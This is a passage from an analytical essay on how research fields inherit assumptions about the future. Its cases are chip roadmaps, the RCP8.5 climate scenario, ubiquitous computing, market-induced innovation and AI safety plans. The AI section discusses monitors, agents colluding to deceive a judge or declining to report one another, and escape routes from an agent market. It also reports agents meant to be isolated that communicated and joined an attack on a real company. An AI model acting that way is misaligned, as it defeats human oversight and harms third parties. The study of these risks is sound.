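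The roadmap cannot have caused the early part of the trend. Spencer and Seidel report that productivity in the industry had risen by 25 to 30 percent a year for nearly three decades, mostly before there was a national roadmap. Some critics go further and argue that Moore's law never described the industry accurately and never drove it. They have a point about the popular form of the law, since a forecast is easy to fulfil if people can change the period and what they count. The objection is weaker against a roadmap that specifies dates and sizes.

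The pace was partly an economic choice. In 1991 a workshop for a government advisory committee concluded that American companies could be about one generation further ahead by 2000 with a special effort. People in the industry generally agreed that this was technically possible but questioned whether it would be worth the money.

By 2001 the organizers had begun to discuss the limits of traditional scaling, which improves chips by making everything on them smaller. They also discussed "equivalent scaling", which gets better electrical performance from new materials. In the 2003 edition they compared silicon with other semiconductors for the first time and greatly expanded their coverage of devices that might replace CMOS. So once the old approach was in difficulty, the organizers added problems that the 1992 planners had excluded. The industry also set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative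 to look for a successor to the silicon transistor, and more than a decade later had not found one. Research that takes this long might have benefited from an earlier start.

When scaling slowed, people in the industry still wanted Moore's law to continue and had every institution they needed to coordinate their work. This suggests that a shared expectation can help an industry reach the limits set by physics and costs, but cannot change those limits. The last edition of the international roadmap was for 2015. The lithography chapter of its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS, 2023), still lists expected requirements and challenges that need work for researchers.

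### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

A climate model needs figures for greenhouse gases to calculate the temperature in 2100. If every research group chose its own figures, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the models or because of the gases. Around 2010, climate researchers therefore adopted four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) as reference scenarios, which many studies use as a common input. The number in each name is the extra energy the planet would be absorbing in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. The lowest pathway is RCP2.6 and the highest RCP8.5.

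In the RCP8.5 scenario, which Riahi and colleagues described in a 2011 paper, population reaches about 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, technology improves modestly, and people burn a great deal of coal without any climate policy. The developers of the four RCPs did not assign likelihoods to them. Even so, many researchers, officials and journalists came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments took no further action.

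Researchers had understandable reasons for using RCP8.5 that did not depend on its being likely. It was the only one of the four RCPs whose developers had left out climate policy, so anyone who wanted a future without such policy had no other choice. Riahi and colleagues had themselves called it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. Strong warming also makes a model's response easier to detect against natural variation in the weather. Once modelling groups had published their RCP8.5 results, researchers studying crops, floods or disease could download them, and using the same scenario as earlier studies made comparison easy.

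Hausfather and Peters criticized the label in a 2020 comment in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. Researchers could still use RCP8.5, they argued, but should present it as an unlikely worst case and use other scenarios for the effects of current policy.

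Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie were harsher in *Distorting the View of Our Climate Future* (2021), arguing that climate research had misused scenarios for more than a decade. They object, among other things, to studies that subtract the damage in a low-emission scenario from the damage in RCP8.5 and call the difference the benefit of climate policy. If the two scenarios also assume different populations and incomes, part of the difference comes from those assumptions rather than from policy.

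Two counts give a rough idea of how widely RCP8.5 is used. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), Pielke and Ritchie reported that a Google Scholar search found roughly 7,000 papers using the scenario from the beginning of 2020 to June 2021. Pielke also found that about two-fifths of the scenario references in the 2021 physical science report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research, were to RCP8.5 or its direct successor, SSP5-8.5. The search count includes papers that criticize RCP8.5 or use it alongside three other scenarios, and the IPCC count may include dozens of mentions from a single chapter. Neither count measures the share of studies that treat RCP8.5 as the expected future, which is the practice the critics object to.

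Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on how the paper treated land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. The first fifteen years are also a weak test, because the pathways start close together and mostly separate later.

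A better defence is that the climate might respond more strongly than expected. If thawing permafrost released large amounts of greenhouse gas, concentrations could be higher than human emissions alone would make them. Engineers who design sea walls also need to know about unlikely bad outcomes. These are good reasons to study a very warm world, but not to describe it as the result of doing nothing. In its 2022 report on reducing emissions, the IPCC similarly said that the highest scenarios had become considerably less likely but could not be ruled out.

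Much of the existing research is still useful if readers organize it by temperature instead of date. A study that uses RCP8.5 to estimate crop losses in 2060 may also give a fair estimate of the losses at the scenario's 2060 level of warming, whenever the world reaches it. This works less well when the effects also depend on time, since ice sheets melt over centuries and farmers can adapt more easily to slow warming than to fast.

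The new scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment exclude emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the modelling groups, consider such emissions no longer plausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. In their highest scenario, governments weaken existing policies. A medium scenario follows current policies, so researchers studying where those policies lead no longer have to use a scenario made for another purpose. But the IPCC assesses published papers, and papers published over several years have used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, so the old assumption will influence the next report too.

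### Weiser's vision of ubiquitous computing

Researchers can also inherit their field's assumptions from a story. In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre PARC, published "The Computer for the Twenty-First Century" in *Scientific American*. He imagined that people would stop noticing the computers around them. Part of the article follows a woman called Sal through her morning. Her alarm clock detects that she is about to wake and asks whether she wants coffee, and her windows show electronic traces of neighbours who have come and gone.

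Reeves, in *Envisioning Ubiquitous Computing* (2012), traces how later researchers used Weiser's vision. In 2000 Gregory Abowd, who had led Classroom 2000, and Elizabeth Mynatt derived a set of research topics from it, including natural interfaces, systems that respond to their context and the automatic recording of everyday experience. A year later Mahadev Satyanarayanan listed capabilities researchers would need to develop, such as working out what a user intends, tracking location and managing energy. He illustrated them with his own stories, which he thought looked feasible within a few years. These steps resemble the promise–requirement cycle, with a piece of fiction as the first promise.

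Reeves's main complaint is that readers of Weiser's article failed to separate fiction, extrapolation from existing technology, and forecasts. When researchers read Sal's morning as a forecast, they took for granted technical abilities that Weiser may have included only to make the story work. It takes one sentence to describe an alarm clock that detects when its owner is about to wake, but getting computers to interpret such situations reliably became one of the field's major research problems.

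Weiser's vision also affected which goals researchers considered. Yvonne Rogers argued that his goal of calm computing led the field to neglect engaging technology. Weiser also wanted computers to be invisible. Researchers commonly took this to mean hidden from sight, but he could also have meant unremarkable, like a light switch. An engineer who accepts the first reading tries to hide a sensor in the wall, while one who accepts the second studies people's routines and may leave the device in plain view.

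Reeves suggests that Weiser was partly addressing the management of Xerox, which was changing from a photocopier company into one that sold complete document services. If so, later researchers used a text meant for a company's managers and the general public as a plan for their field. Reeves's suggestion is an inference, and the rebranding cited as support came three years after Weiser's article. But it is consistent with Weiser's focus on technical problems when he wrote for computer scientists in 1993.

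In *Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2007), Genevieve Bell and Paul Dourish argued that ubiquitous computing researchers were still pursuing a future imagined around 1990. They thought ubiquitous computing had already arrived, but in a form that researchers did not recognize. Their examples were Singapore and South Korea, where people already used networks and mobile devices throughout daily life, under particular government policies and social customs. Bell and Dourish described this computing as messy, whereas Weiser's followers expected computing to blend smoothly into its surroundings. Researchers who always place their vision just ahead of the present can treat patchy networks and incompatible systems as temporary obstacles, but if the future has already arrived, these are among the main things to study.

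Expectations about chips also supported the vision of ubiquitous computing. Reeves notes that researchers routinely used Moore's law to argue that processors would become cheap and small enough to put anywhere, although chipmakers were themselves using the law to set production targets. The vision therefore depended partly on chipmakers continuing to believe the forecast.

Reeves also credits the vision with motivating people, helping to create a research community, attracting funding and leading researchers to explore many difficult technical and social questions. Such a vision may come true only in part. Promoters of virtual reality had earlier predicted that it would end television, but by 2012 it was being used more narrowly, for games, military training and the treatment of phobias. Reeves bases his argument on a close reading of a few prominent texts, so he can show how assumptions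 passed from one text to another but not how common they were.

### Futures in highly cited papers

In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger body of work to see how human–computer interaction, the field that includes most research on ubiquitous computing, had treated the future over the previous 15 years. Antti Salovaara, who co-wrote the essay on the present–future gap, was on the team.

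They searched 11 leading journals and conferences in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, using keywords about the future and citation figures to find influential papers. They then read the introductions, discussions and conclusions, and separated papers that mentioned the future briefly from those that dealt with it more fully. This left 205 papers, which they read in full and analysed under four headings:

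- what kind of knowledge about the future the researchers claim to have
- how they deal with uncertainty and with events that could turn out differently
- whether they connect the technology with wider systems, such as the economy and the environment
- what story they tell about the future, and whose story it is

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that technology still drives most thinking about the future in the field. They describe the field's visions as largely implicit and narrow, with little attention to uncertainty or to the steps between the present and the imagined future. They also find a growing body of work that challenges technology-centred visions, for instance by exploring several futures or focusing on human experience. In their view, Weiser's vision was highly influential and mostly reproduced the ideals of middle-class Americans.

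Sanchez and colleagues selected the 205 papers because they discuss the future at some length. If even these tend to start from technology, typical papers in the field probably examine their assumptions less. The selection may also make the new critical work look more common than it is. Because the papers were also chosen by citations, which take time to accumulate, the most influential recent work may be missing. Highly cited papers are still the right ones to study to learn which assumptions later researchers are likely to inherit.

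## How expected markets and prices steer research

Money can steer a field even when researchers share no vision like Weiser's, because companies have a reason to work on inventions they expect people to buy. Funders in the promise–requirement cycle respond to promises, but companies also respond to prices and the number of likely buyers, an effect economists call induced innovation. The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input to production, such as labour, becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it.

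It is hard to show that demand causes research. Large markets and busy research fields often go together, but sometimes this is because a scientific advance came first and produced something people want to buy. Economists therefore look for differences in expected demand that have little to do with the state of the science, and check whether there is more research where expected demand is higher.

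### Energy prices and patents

Oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1979, mainly because of political events in the Middle East. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) examined US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that inventors turned to energy technologies when energy became more expensive. In the long run, a 10% higher energy price raised these technologies' share of patents by about 3.5%.

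Patents responded to price changes gradually. Popp's equation gives recent prices more weight than older ones, which is equivalent to assuming that inventors predict future prices by averaging past ones. He estimates that the latest year gets about a sixth of the weight. If the price doubles from 100 to 200 and stays there, such an inventor expects about 117 after one year and 161 after five, so more than half of the effect on patents arrives within five years. But the research itself could also cause the delay, since an inventor who expected 200 immediately might still need several years to produce something worth patenting. Popp observed prices and patents, but had to assume how inventors formed their expectations.

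The main threat to Popp's conclusion is that some technologies may have been ready for progress regardless of prices. To allow for this, he used citations between patents to measure how useful the existing knowledge was. He found that more useful knowledge also led to more patents, and that leaving it out made the estimates worse. Government energy programmes also grew in the 1970s, and their influence is difficult to separate completely from that of prices.

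Higher prices may also redirect research without increasing the total amount. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) used old Sears catalogues to study air conditioners and other products, and found that energy prices affected the direction of innovation for many products but not its overall rate.

### The baby boom and new drugs

Drug companies can predict some of their future market decades ahead, because everyone who will be 50 in 20 years is already 30. In the United States, the baby boom after the Second World War made one generation unusually large. As that generation aged, the market for drugs used mainly by young adults grew first, then the market for drugs used in middle age.

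Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used demographic changes to test whether a larger expected market leads to more new drugs. They estimated the potential market for each category of drug from how much people of different ages spent on it and from changes in the population and its income. They compared these estimates with the number of new drugs approved between 1970 and 2000. The birth rate around 1950 cannot have depended on which drugs companies would be able to develop in the 1990s, so it is a good source of variation in market size.

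In a January 2004 draft, Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. They also reported a large effect on new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that regulators have not approved before.

A 5% increase in new drugs for each 1% increase in market size is surprisingly large. If this relationship held for big changes, doubling the market would produce 32 times as many new drugs. A later study using other data and methods, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), estimated an increase of only about 0.23%, which would mean 17% more drugs from a doubled market. Both estimates suggest that companies develop more drugs for larger markets, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

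Coincidence could also explain part of Acemoglu and Linn's result, because drugs for the illnesses of middle age may have become easier to develop just as the baby boomers reached middle age. The result generally held when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for changes in the technology of drug research, but they could only control for changes that somebody had measured. The baby boomers also reached each age only once, so they could not check whether the same thing would happen again.

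### Cancer trials and the wait for results

A company may also neglect a drug because its trials would take too long. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and drug companies usually apply before they run their main clinical trials. Suppose one drug needs five years of trials and another needs 15, and each would earn $100 million a year under patent. The first would earn $1.5 billion over 15 years of protected sales, while the second would earn $500 million over five years, even if it would help just as many patients over the following century.

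In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied whether companies underinvest in long-term cancer research. In their model, underinvestment results from the fixed patent term and from short-termism, in which companies value early profits more than society does. Cancer is a useful case because trials that must show a drug prolongs life take longer when patients live longer, so they are shorter for late-stage cancers than for early-stage cancers or prevention.

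Budish and colleagues combined a register of cancer trials with US survival statistics. About 10% of patients whose cancer has spread to other parts of the body survive for five years, compared with about 70% of those whose cancer has not spread. There were roughly 12,000 trials for the first group, 6,000 for the second, and only about 500 for cancer prevention. Across types and stages of cancer, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

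Factors other than the wait could explain these differences. Scientists may have had better ideas for treating advanced cancer, or dying patients may have been more willing to try an experimental drug. Two further comparisons make these explanations less likely. For blood cancers, regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that can stand in for survival, such as the disappearance of cancer cells. Trials of these treatments therefore need not wait for patients to die, and as survival improved, research on them did not fall in the same way. The decline was also steeper for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. Public researchers work with the same science but depend less on patents, although they may choose different kinds of trial for other reasons.

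Budish and colleagues consider three remedies: more use of surrogate endpoints, research subsidies aimed at long projects, and changes to the design of patents. For example, a patent that began when a drug reached the market would give both drugs in the invented case equally long protection. Surrogate endpoints can do more because they also produce results sooner. Their risk is that a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

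### Crops bred for the pests of rich countries

Agricultural research offers the closest parallel to Akrich's solar lighting kit, because researchers develop many seeds and pesticides in one environment that farmers might need in another. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) examines how far this explains the large differences in farm productivity between countries. Economists have long suggested that technology from rich countries suits the conditions there and works less well elsewhere, but they have found this fit difficult to measure.

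Moscona and Sastry studied crop pests and pathogens, including insects, fungi and viruses. A maize variety that resists one insect may be vulnerable to another, so breeders have to decide which pests to work on. The western corn rootworm is a major pest in the United States, while the maize stalk borer, a moth whose caterpillars bore into the plant, is a major pest in sub-Saharan Africa. In slides about the research, Moscona (2023) counted just five biotechnology patents for the stalk borer.

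Their data cover the known pests of each crop and the countries in which each pest lives. For a given crop, the ecological mismatch between two countries is

Mismatch = 1 − (number of pests in both countries) / √(pests in country A × pests in country B)

Suppose 100 maize pests live in country A and 64 in country B, and 40 live in both. The square root of 100 × 64 is 80, so the mismatch is 1 − 40/80, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the two countries had exactly the same pests and 1 if they shared none. Dividing by the square root adjusts for the number of pests in each country, since two countries with many pests are likely to share more by chance.

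The measure varies by crop, so Moscona and Sastry can compare crops within the same country. This matters because poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, including roads, schools and access to credit. If a country's wheat pests resemble those of the United States but its maize pests do not, its poverty cannot easily explain why its farmers get more use out of American wheat than American maize.

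The first part of the argument is that inventors concentrate on pests in their own countries. The slides give these averages, from a 2022 version of the research that used text analysis to link agricultural patents to pests:

| Patents counted | Pests compared | Average patents per pest |
|---|---|---|
| By inventors in one country | Present in that country | 1.7 |
| By inventors in one country | Absent from that country | 0.1 |
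| Worldwide | Present in the United States | 57.2 |
| Worldwide | Absent from the United States | 11.1 |
| Worldwide | Found only in the United States | 42.1 |
| Worldwide | Found only in India | 1.9 |
| Worldwide | Found only in Brazil | 1.0 |

The last three rows cover pests that each live in only one country. A pest found only in the United States has about 22 times as many patents as one found only in India, and this difference can't be explained by American pests also being widespread elsewhere. Part of it may come from how readily inventors in each country apply for patents, because an Indian breeder could develop a resistant variety and release it without one.

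Breeders register new plant varieties in the countries where they want legal protection, so a variety that appears in two countries' records has probably moved from one to the other. Moscona and Sastry find that fewer varieties of a crop move between two countries when the crop's pests differ greatly between them. Countries also produce less of a crop when their pests differ more from those of the countries that lead research on it.

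The Green Revolution provides a historical test. In the 1960s, international research centres bred high-yielding wheat in Mexico and rice in the Philippines, and many poorer countries began to grow the new varieties. Farmers adopted them less, and production grew less, where local pests differed more from those around the breeding centres. This difference appeared after the centres started work, so the main result is less likely to reflect only some permanent feature of places with unusual pests.

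Moscona and Sastry combine these results with an economic model to estimate the effect on whole countries. They conclude that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. Without the mismatch, those differences would be smaller by roughly that proportion, but other causes account for most of them. The figure depends on the model as well as the data, because nobody has observed a world in which research suits every country equally well.

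Pest records could also mislead. Countries with more plant scientists probably identify more of their pests, so two countries may appear to share few pests because one has not identified all of its own. Ships that carry seeds between countries can also carry insects, so two countries that trade a lot of maize might share both maize pests and maize varieties, even if the pests did not affect which varieties grew well. Comparing several crops for the same pair of countries removes the effect of trade in general, but not of trade in one particular crop. The research had not finished peer review in November 2025, when the CV of Moscona (2025) listed it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

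If the estimates are roughly right, the location of new research matters as well as the amount. Growth in Brazilian or Indian agricultural research would help countries with similar pests more than the same growth in American research would. Climate change could move pests into new regions, so seeds from the countries that now lead in research might suit some places better than they do today and others worse.

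### Incentives and unnoticed assumptions

All four studies measure what people did when prices, markets or waiting times differed. Because they don't measure what researchers believed, they don't show how often an implicit assumption was the reason a problem was neglected.

Two hypothetical seed companies both breed maize to resist the rootworm and ignore the stalk borer. The first company's managers know about the stalk borer but expect that African farmers can afford only a small fraction of what American farmers pay. The second company's managers intend to sell the same seed in America and Africa and have never asked whether the pests are the same. The companies would have identical patents, and their seed would fail in the same African fields.

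In terms of the requirements formula, the first company's requirement is to protect American maize, and its assumptions about American pests are true. Its seed does what the company intended, though the requirement doesn't cover African farmers. The second company's requirement includes African maize, which makes its domain knowledge false, so the company will not meet its own requirement.

The two companies need different remedies. A list of African pests might be enough to change the second company's research, but the first already knows about them. It would need a paying customer, such as a government that promised in advance to buy resistant seed. A study could separate the two causes by giving randomly chosen breeders information about foreign pests, and giving others the same information along with an offer to buy. If the information alone changed breeders' plans, they had probably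 overlooked something. If they changed their plans only when they also received the offer, the obstacle was a lack of incentive.

Without such a study, the evidence that incentives explain a good deal is indirect. In the cancer research, the wait made more difference to private funders, who have more to lose from a shorter period of protected sales. In earlier work on American farming, Moscona and Sastry found that inventors turned toward crops facing more extreme heat, and that the resulting inventions had offset about 20% of the heat damage since 1960. Agricultural researchers can evidently notice a changing environment when the affected farmers are a profitable market.

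Incentives explain less about the Green Revolution. The international centres worked for poorer countries and did not depend on selling seed to rich ones, yet their varieties did best where the pests were similar to those at the breeding sites. The breeders may have overlooked the pests elsewhere, or they may have known about them but had too little money to breed for every region.

A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog argues that a mismatch between seed and farmers' needs matters most where seed companies face little competition, because they are under less pressure to take account of differences between farmers. In a competitive market, a company that neglected some farmers, deliberately or by accident, might lose them to a rival with better-adapted seed.

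A deliberate choice can also become an unnoticed assumption, as Dewar described with successful plans. Twenty years after a seed company chose to serve American customers, its breeders may not know that anyone decided to leave out other countries. If African farmers have since become able to pay, the original reason for ignoring the stalk borer no longer holds, but the breeders will not learn this from tests in American fields.

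Even a company that deliberately chooses its research for profit relies on an assumption about the future, because it does not yet know the prices at which it will sell the results. An engineer who began a ten-year project on synthetic fuel in 1980 had good reason to expect expensive oil, but the price collapsed in 1986, four years before the project was due to end.

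## What AI safety research assumes about future systems and their use

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems. Unlike the synthetic fuel engineer, who knew what the product would be but had to guess its price, they often have to guess what the systems will be like, who will use them and how fast they will improve. Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, has published a research plan that states its main guesses and explains which work depends on each.

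### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deal only with severe harm, meaning harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. For most risks, they think a company can release a product in stages, watch for trouble and correct it. This won't work for a disaster that nobody can undo, so they have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the danger. They base their preparations on five assumptions:

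| Assumption | Meaning | Research it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Developers keep improving AI through more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search | Ways to judge and correct what a system learns in training |
| No human ceiling | AI keeps improving after it matches the most capable people | Using AI systems to help people oversee AI systems |
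| Uncertain timelines | Very capable AI might arrive by 2030 or much later | Measures that a company could apply at short notice |
| Possible acceleration | AI that does research could speed up its own development | Using AI to speed up safety research as well |
| Approximate continuity | Abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort | Testing on current models, and preparing for the next few generations |

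The first two assumptions explain much of the plan. If developers keep using machine learning to build AI systems, they need a training signal that indicates which actions are good. People can provide it only while they can judge the actions, and if AI abilities don't stop at the human level, at some point people can't. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. They therefore want to develop amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In one version, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge, who may understand a flaw that they couldn't have found themselves.

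Good oversight will probably take a lot of resources, so the plan also includes monitors that need fewer. These check everything and pass on only the suspicious cases. Oversight during training covers only the situations that come up there, so researchers also have to look for other situations in which the system fails and train it on those.

Because Shah and colleagues assume that very capable AI might exist by 2030, they concentrate on safety measures that fit into today's training process. They leave slower theoretical work out of the main plan, though they consider it worth funding. If AI also speeds up AI research, human safety researchers could not keep up alone, and AI would eventually have to do most of the intellectual work in safety.

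Assuming approximate continuity keeps safety planning manageable, because nobody could complete a plan that had to cope with arbitrarily powerful systems appearing without warning. The approach Shah and colleagues propose can tolerate sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. The evidence they cite is reasonable but leaves considerable uncertainty. In one study, a researcher predicted average scores on broad tests for models trained with ten times as much computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. With an error that size, a system predicted to complete a dangerous task 40% of the time could complete it 60% of the time.

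The continuity assumption will also be hard for outsiders to check, because it relates progress to inputs rather than to time. Suppose a company's AI systems do ten times as much research in a month as its staff used to, and its next model is far better. Shah and colleagues could still count this as continuous, since the research effort grew as well. An outsider who saw only the better model could not tell whether the assumption had failed.

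They describe two ways in which the first assumption could fail. Progress under the current paradigm might slow almost to a stop before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of their research would then matter less, but the plan would "fail relatively gracefully", because the danger would have shrunk too. Alternatively, a new way of building AI might replace the current one. Many of their plans would then be unsuitable, which would leave people unprotected, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

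Shah and colleagues think a change of paradigm is unlikely in the near future, because they know of no alternative that comes close to the current approach, companies have put huge sums into hardware for it, and a large workforce has trained in it. When companies invest in an approach because they expect it to last, their investment helps it last, as with the chip industry's roadmaps. But Shah and colleagues also mention that rising costs give companies more reason to look for something cheaper.

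A reader in a hurry could miss the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. The paper's long opening summary lists only four background assumptions, and it mentions this one just in a phrase in the item on the human ceiling.

### One system or many

Shah and colleagues also set aside what they call structural risks. These are harms that arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented by changing just one of them. Each risk may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI company cannot create by itself. Their plan therefore mostly concerns whether one developer's system does what that developer intends.

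Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had questioned this focus five years earlier. They describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine, and distinguish four cases by the number of people and systems involved. The examples here are invented:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organization** | Single/single: a manager's assistant books a trip | Single/multi: the manager has one agent for flights and another for hotels |
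| **Several people or organizations** | Multi/single: two companies share one booking system | Multi/multi: thousands of travellers' agents compete for the same seats |

In the single/single case, one person delegates tasks to one AI system. An organization counts as one person if its members agree well enough for the system to treat them as one. Critch and Krueger found that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concerned this case. They thought this was understandable because it is still hard to make a system do what even one person wants.

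Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" holds that single/single delegation, in which one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system, would not last if it worked. Outsiders would want a share in controlling a system that powerful, and its creators might start to disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and competitors would try to build their own. If Critch and Krueger are right, researchers who solve the single/single problem will help to make false their own assumption that there is one stakeholder and one system.

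Five years later, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, found that the vast majority of AI safety research still dealt with a single system, often with a single person implicitly in mind. They cite well-known papers rather than a count, but several of those papers set the field's agenda.

Hammond and colleagues explain why it is not enough to *align* each system, or make it act as whoever it serves wishes. Suppose two petrol stations each let an AI agent set prices to maximize the owner's profit. Each agent learns that the other responds to every price cut with its own, so both keep their prices high. Drivers pay more, even though the agents have done what their owners wanted. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, in which agents cooperate when people need them to compete. They also describe miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal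 get in each other's way, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to reach an agreement that would suit them all.

Small error rates can also add up. If a task passes through 100 agents and each independently has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer who tested one agent alone would measure only the 1% rate.

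Plans for making a single AI system safe often involve several systems. For example, two copies of a model can expose each other's flaws to a judge, but only if they act as opponents rather than cooperate to deceive the judge. Hammond and colleagues say that very few studies have examined how well such methods withstand collusion. Shah and colleagues want any argument that a system is safe to allow for monitors that choose not to report the system.

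In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that hundreds of OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and taken part in an attack on a real company during an evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated. They all belonged to one developer, so the case is weak evidence of how agents with different owners would behave, but it shows that researchers cannot assume agents are isolated just because they were meant to be.

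### A general intelligence made of many parts

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a different group at Google DeepMind, propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the first AGI may be a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

In one example, a group of AI agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. A larger network that could do the same across most kinds of intellectual work would be an AGI. It might have no owner and no clear date of arrival, and people might not notice it for some time.

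The argument is partly economic. The most powerful models are expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers have reason to build many specialized agents. Shared technical standards already let agents find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues add that adoption could still be slow, because organizations had to reorganize before they benefited much from electricity or computers.

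Another part of the argument, that no single agent was close to general ability, has weakened since publication. At that time, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put one model at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks could measure reliably. As single systems improve, a patchwork of systems is less likely to reach general ability first. The point about cost still holds, and the concern about interactions does too, since even AGI-level systems would have to deal with one another.

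The hypothesis leads to a different list of problems. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade with one another in a controlled market, partly closed off from the Internet and the financial system. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and might have to deposit money that it would lose if it behaved harmfully. Trading would automatically slow or stop if activity rose suspiciously fast. They also propose charging agents for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee, because the material would make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.

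This market is the first of four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues say that layers protect well if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. But the researchers expect that many agents may be copies of the same model, in which case one flaw could affect the traders, the automated monitors and the AI judges that decide whether an agent has kept its contract. The market would also need contact with the outside world to be useful, and each point of contact is a possible way out.

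A patchwork would weaken part of DeepMind's other plan. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues want developers to control access to dangerous abilities. This assumes that the abilities arise in advanced models from a few large developers, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this could change. If a dangerous ability came from combining parts that are each easy to copy, an attacker could rebuild a protected part without its protections.

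### Whether single systems should come first

Many researchers could accept all this and still work on single systems. Hammond and colleagues themselves say that multi-agent risks have received little attention partly because people have not solved the simpler problem of making one advanced system safe. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in their market to be individually aligned. People probably could not trust a network of agents if they could not trust any of its members.

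Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that would justify working first on making single AI systems reliable. If people had such systems, they could agree on how to use them through treaties and other non-technical means. The Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that countries can cooperate in this way. The pessimistic view is that technology may move too fast for such agreements. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, interactions between competing firms' trading programs caused a sudden fall in the US stock market.

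Critch and Krueger conclude that it is wise to prepare for many people and many systems before the need arises, though they don't try to settle which view is right. Their list of research directions is consistent with this, since 17 of the 29 go beyond the single/single case of one person and one system.

The Montreal Protocol is a less reassuring precedent if AI develops quickly. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. At that pace, a treaty on a danger discovered in 2026 would be signed in 2040. Safe single systems may be necessary for safe networks, but this doesn't mean work on networks has to wait, especially if that work has a long lead time.

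The order also makes more sense for some kinds of research than others. A method for reading a model's internal workings would probably still be useful when many copies of the model interact, but a test of how the model behaves alone is less likely to carry over, because other agents may put it in situations the test didn't cover. Aligned systems would also help governments directly. Shah and colleagues point out that if developers can train a model to meet almost any target, regulators can require them to meet a specific one.

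### Use before public release

Many safety measures assume that a product's use begins when customers get it. DeepMind's protections against misuse, for example, include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do, and limiting some abilities to approved customers. Shah and colleagues also say that if a company overlooks one of its model's abilities, users will probably discover it.

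But AI companies use their own systems before anyone else can, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

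These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and people still supervised the work. The share of code a system writes is also a poor measure of its share of the research, because a person may spend days deciding what to try and then let the system write the program in minutes. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

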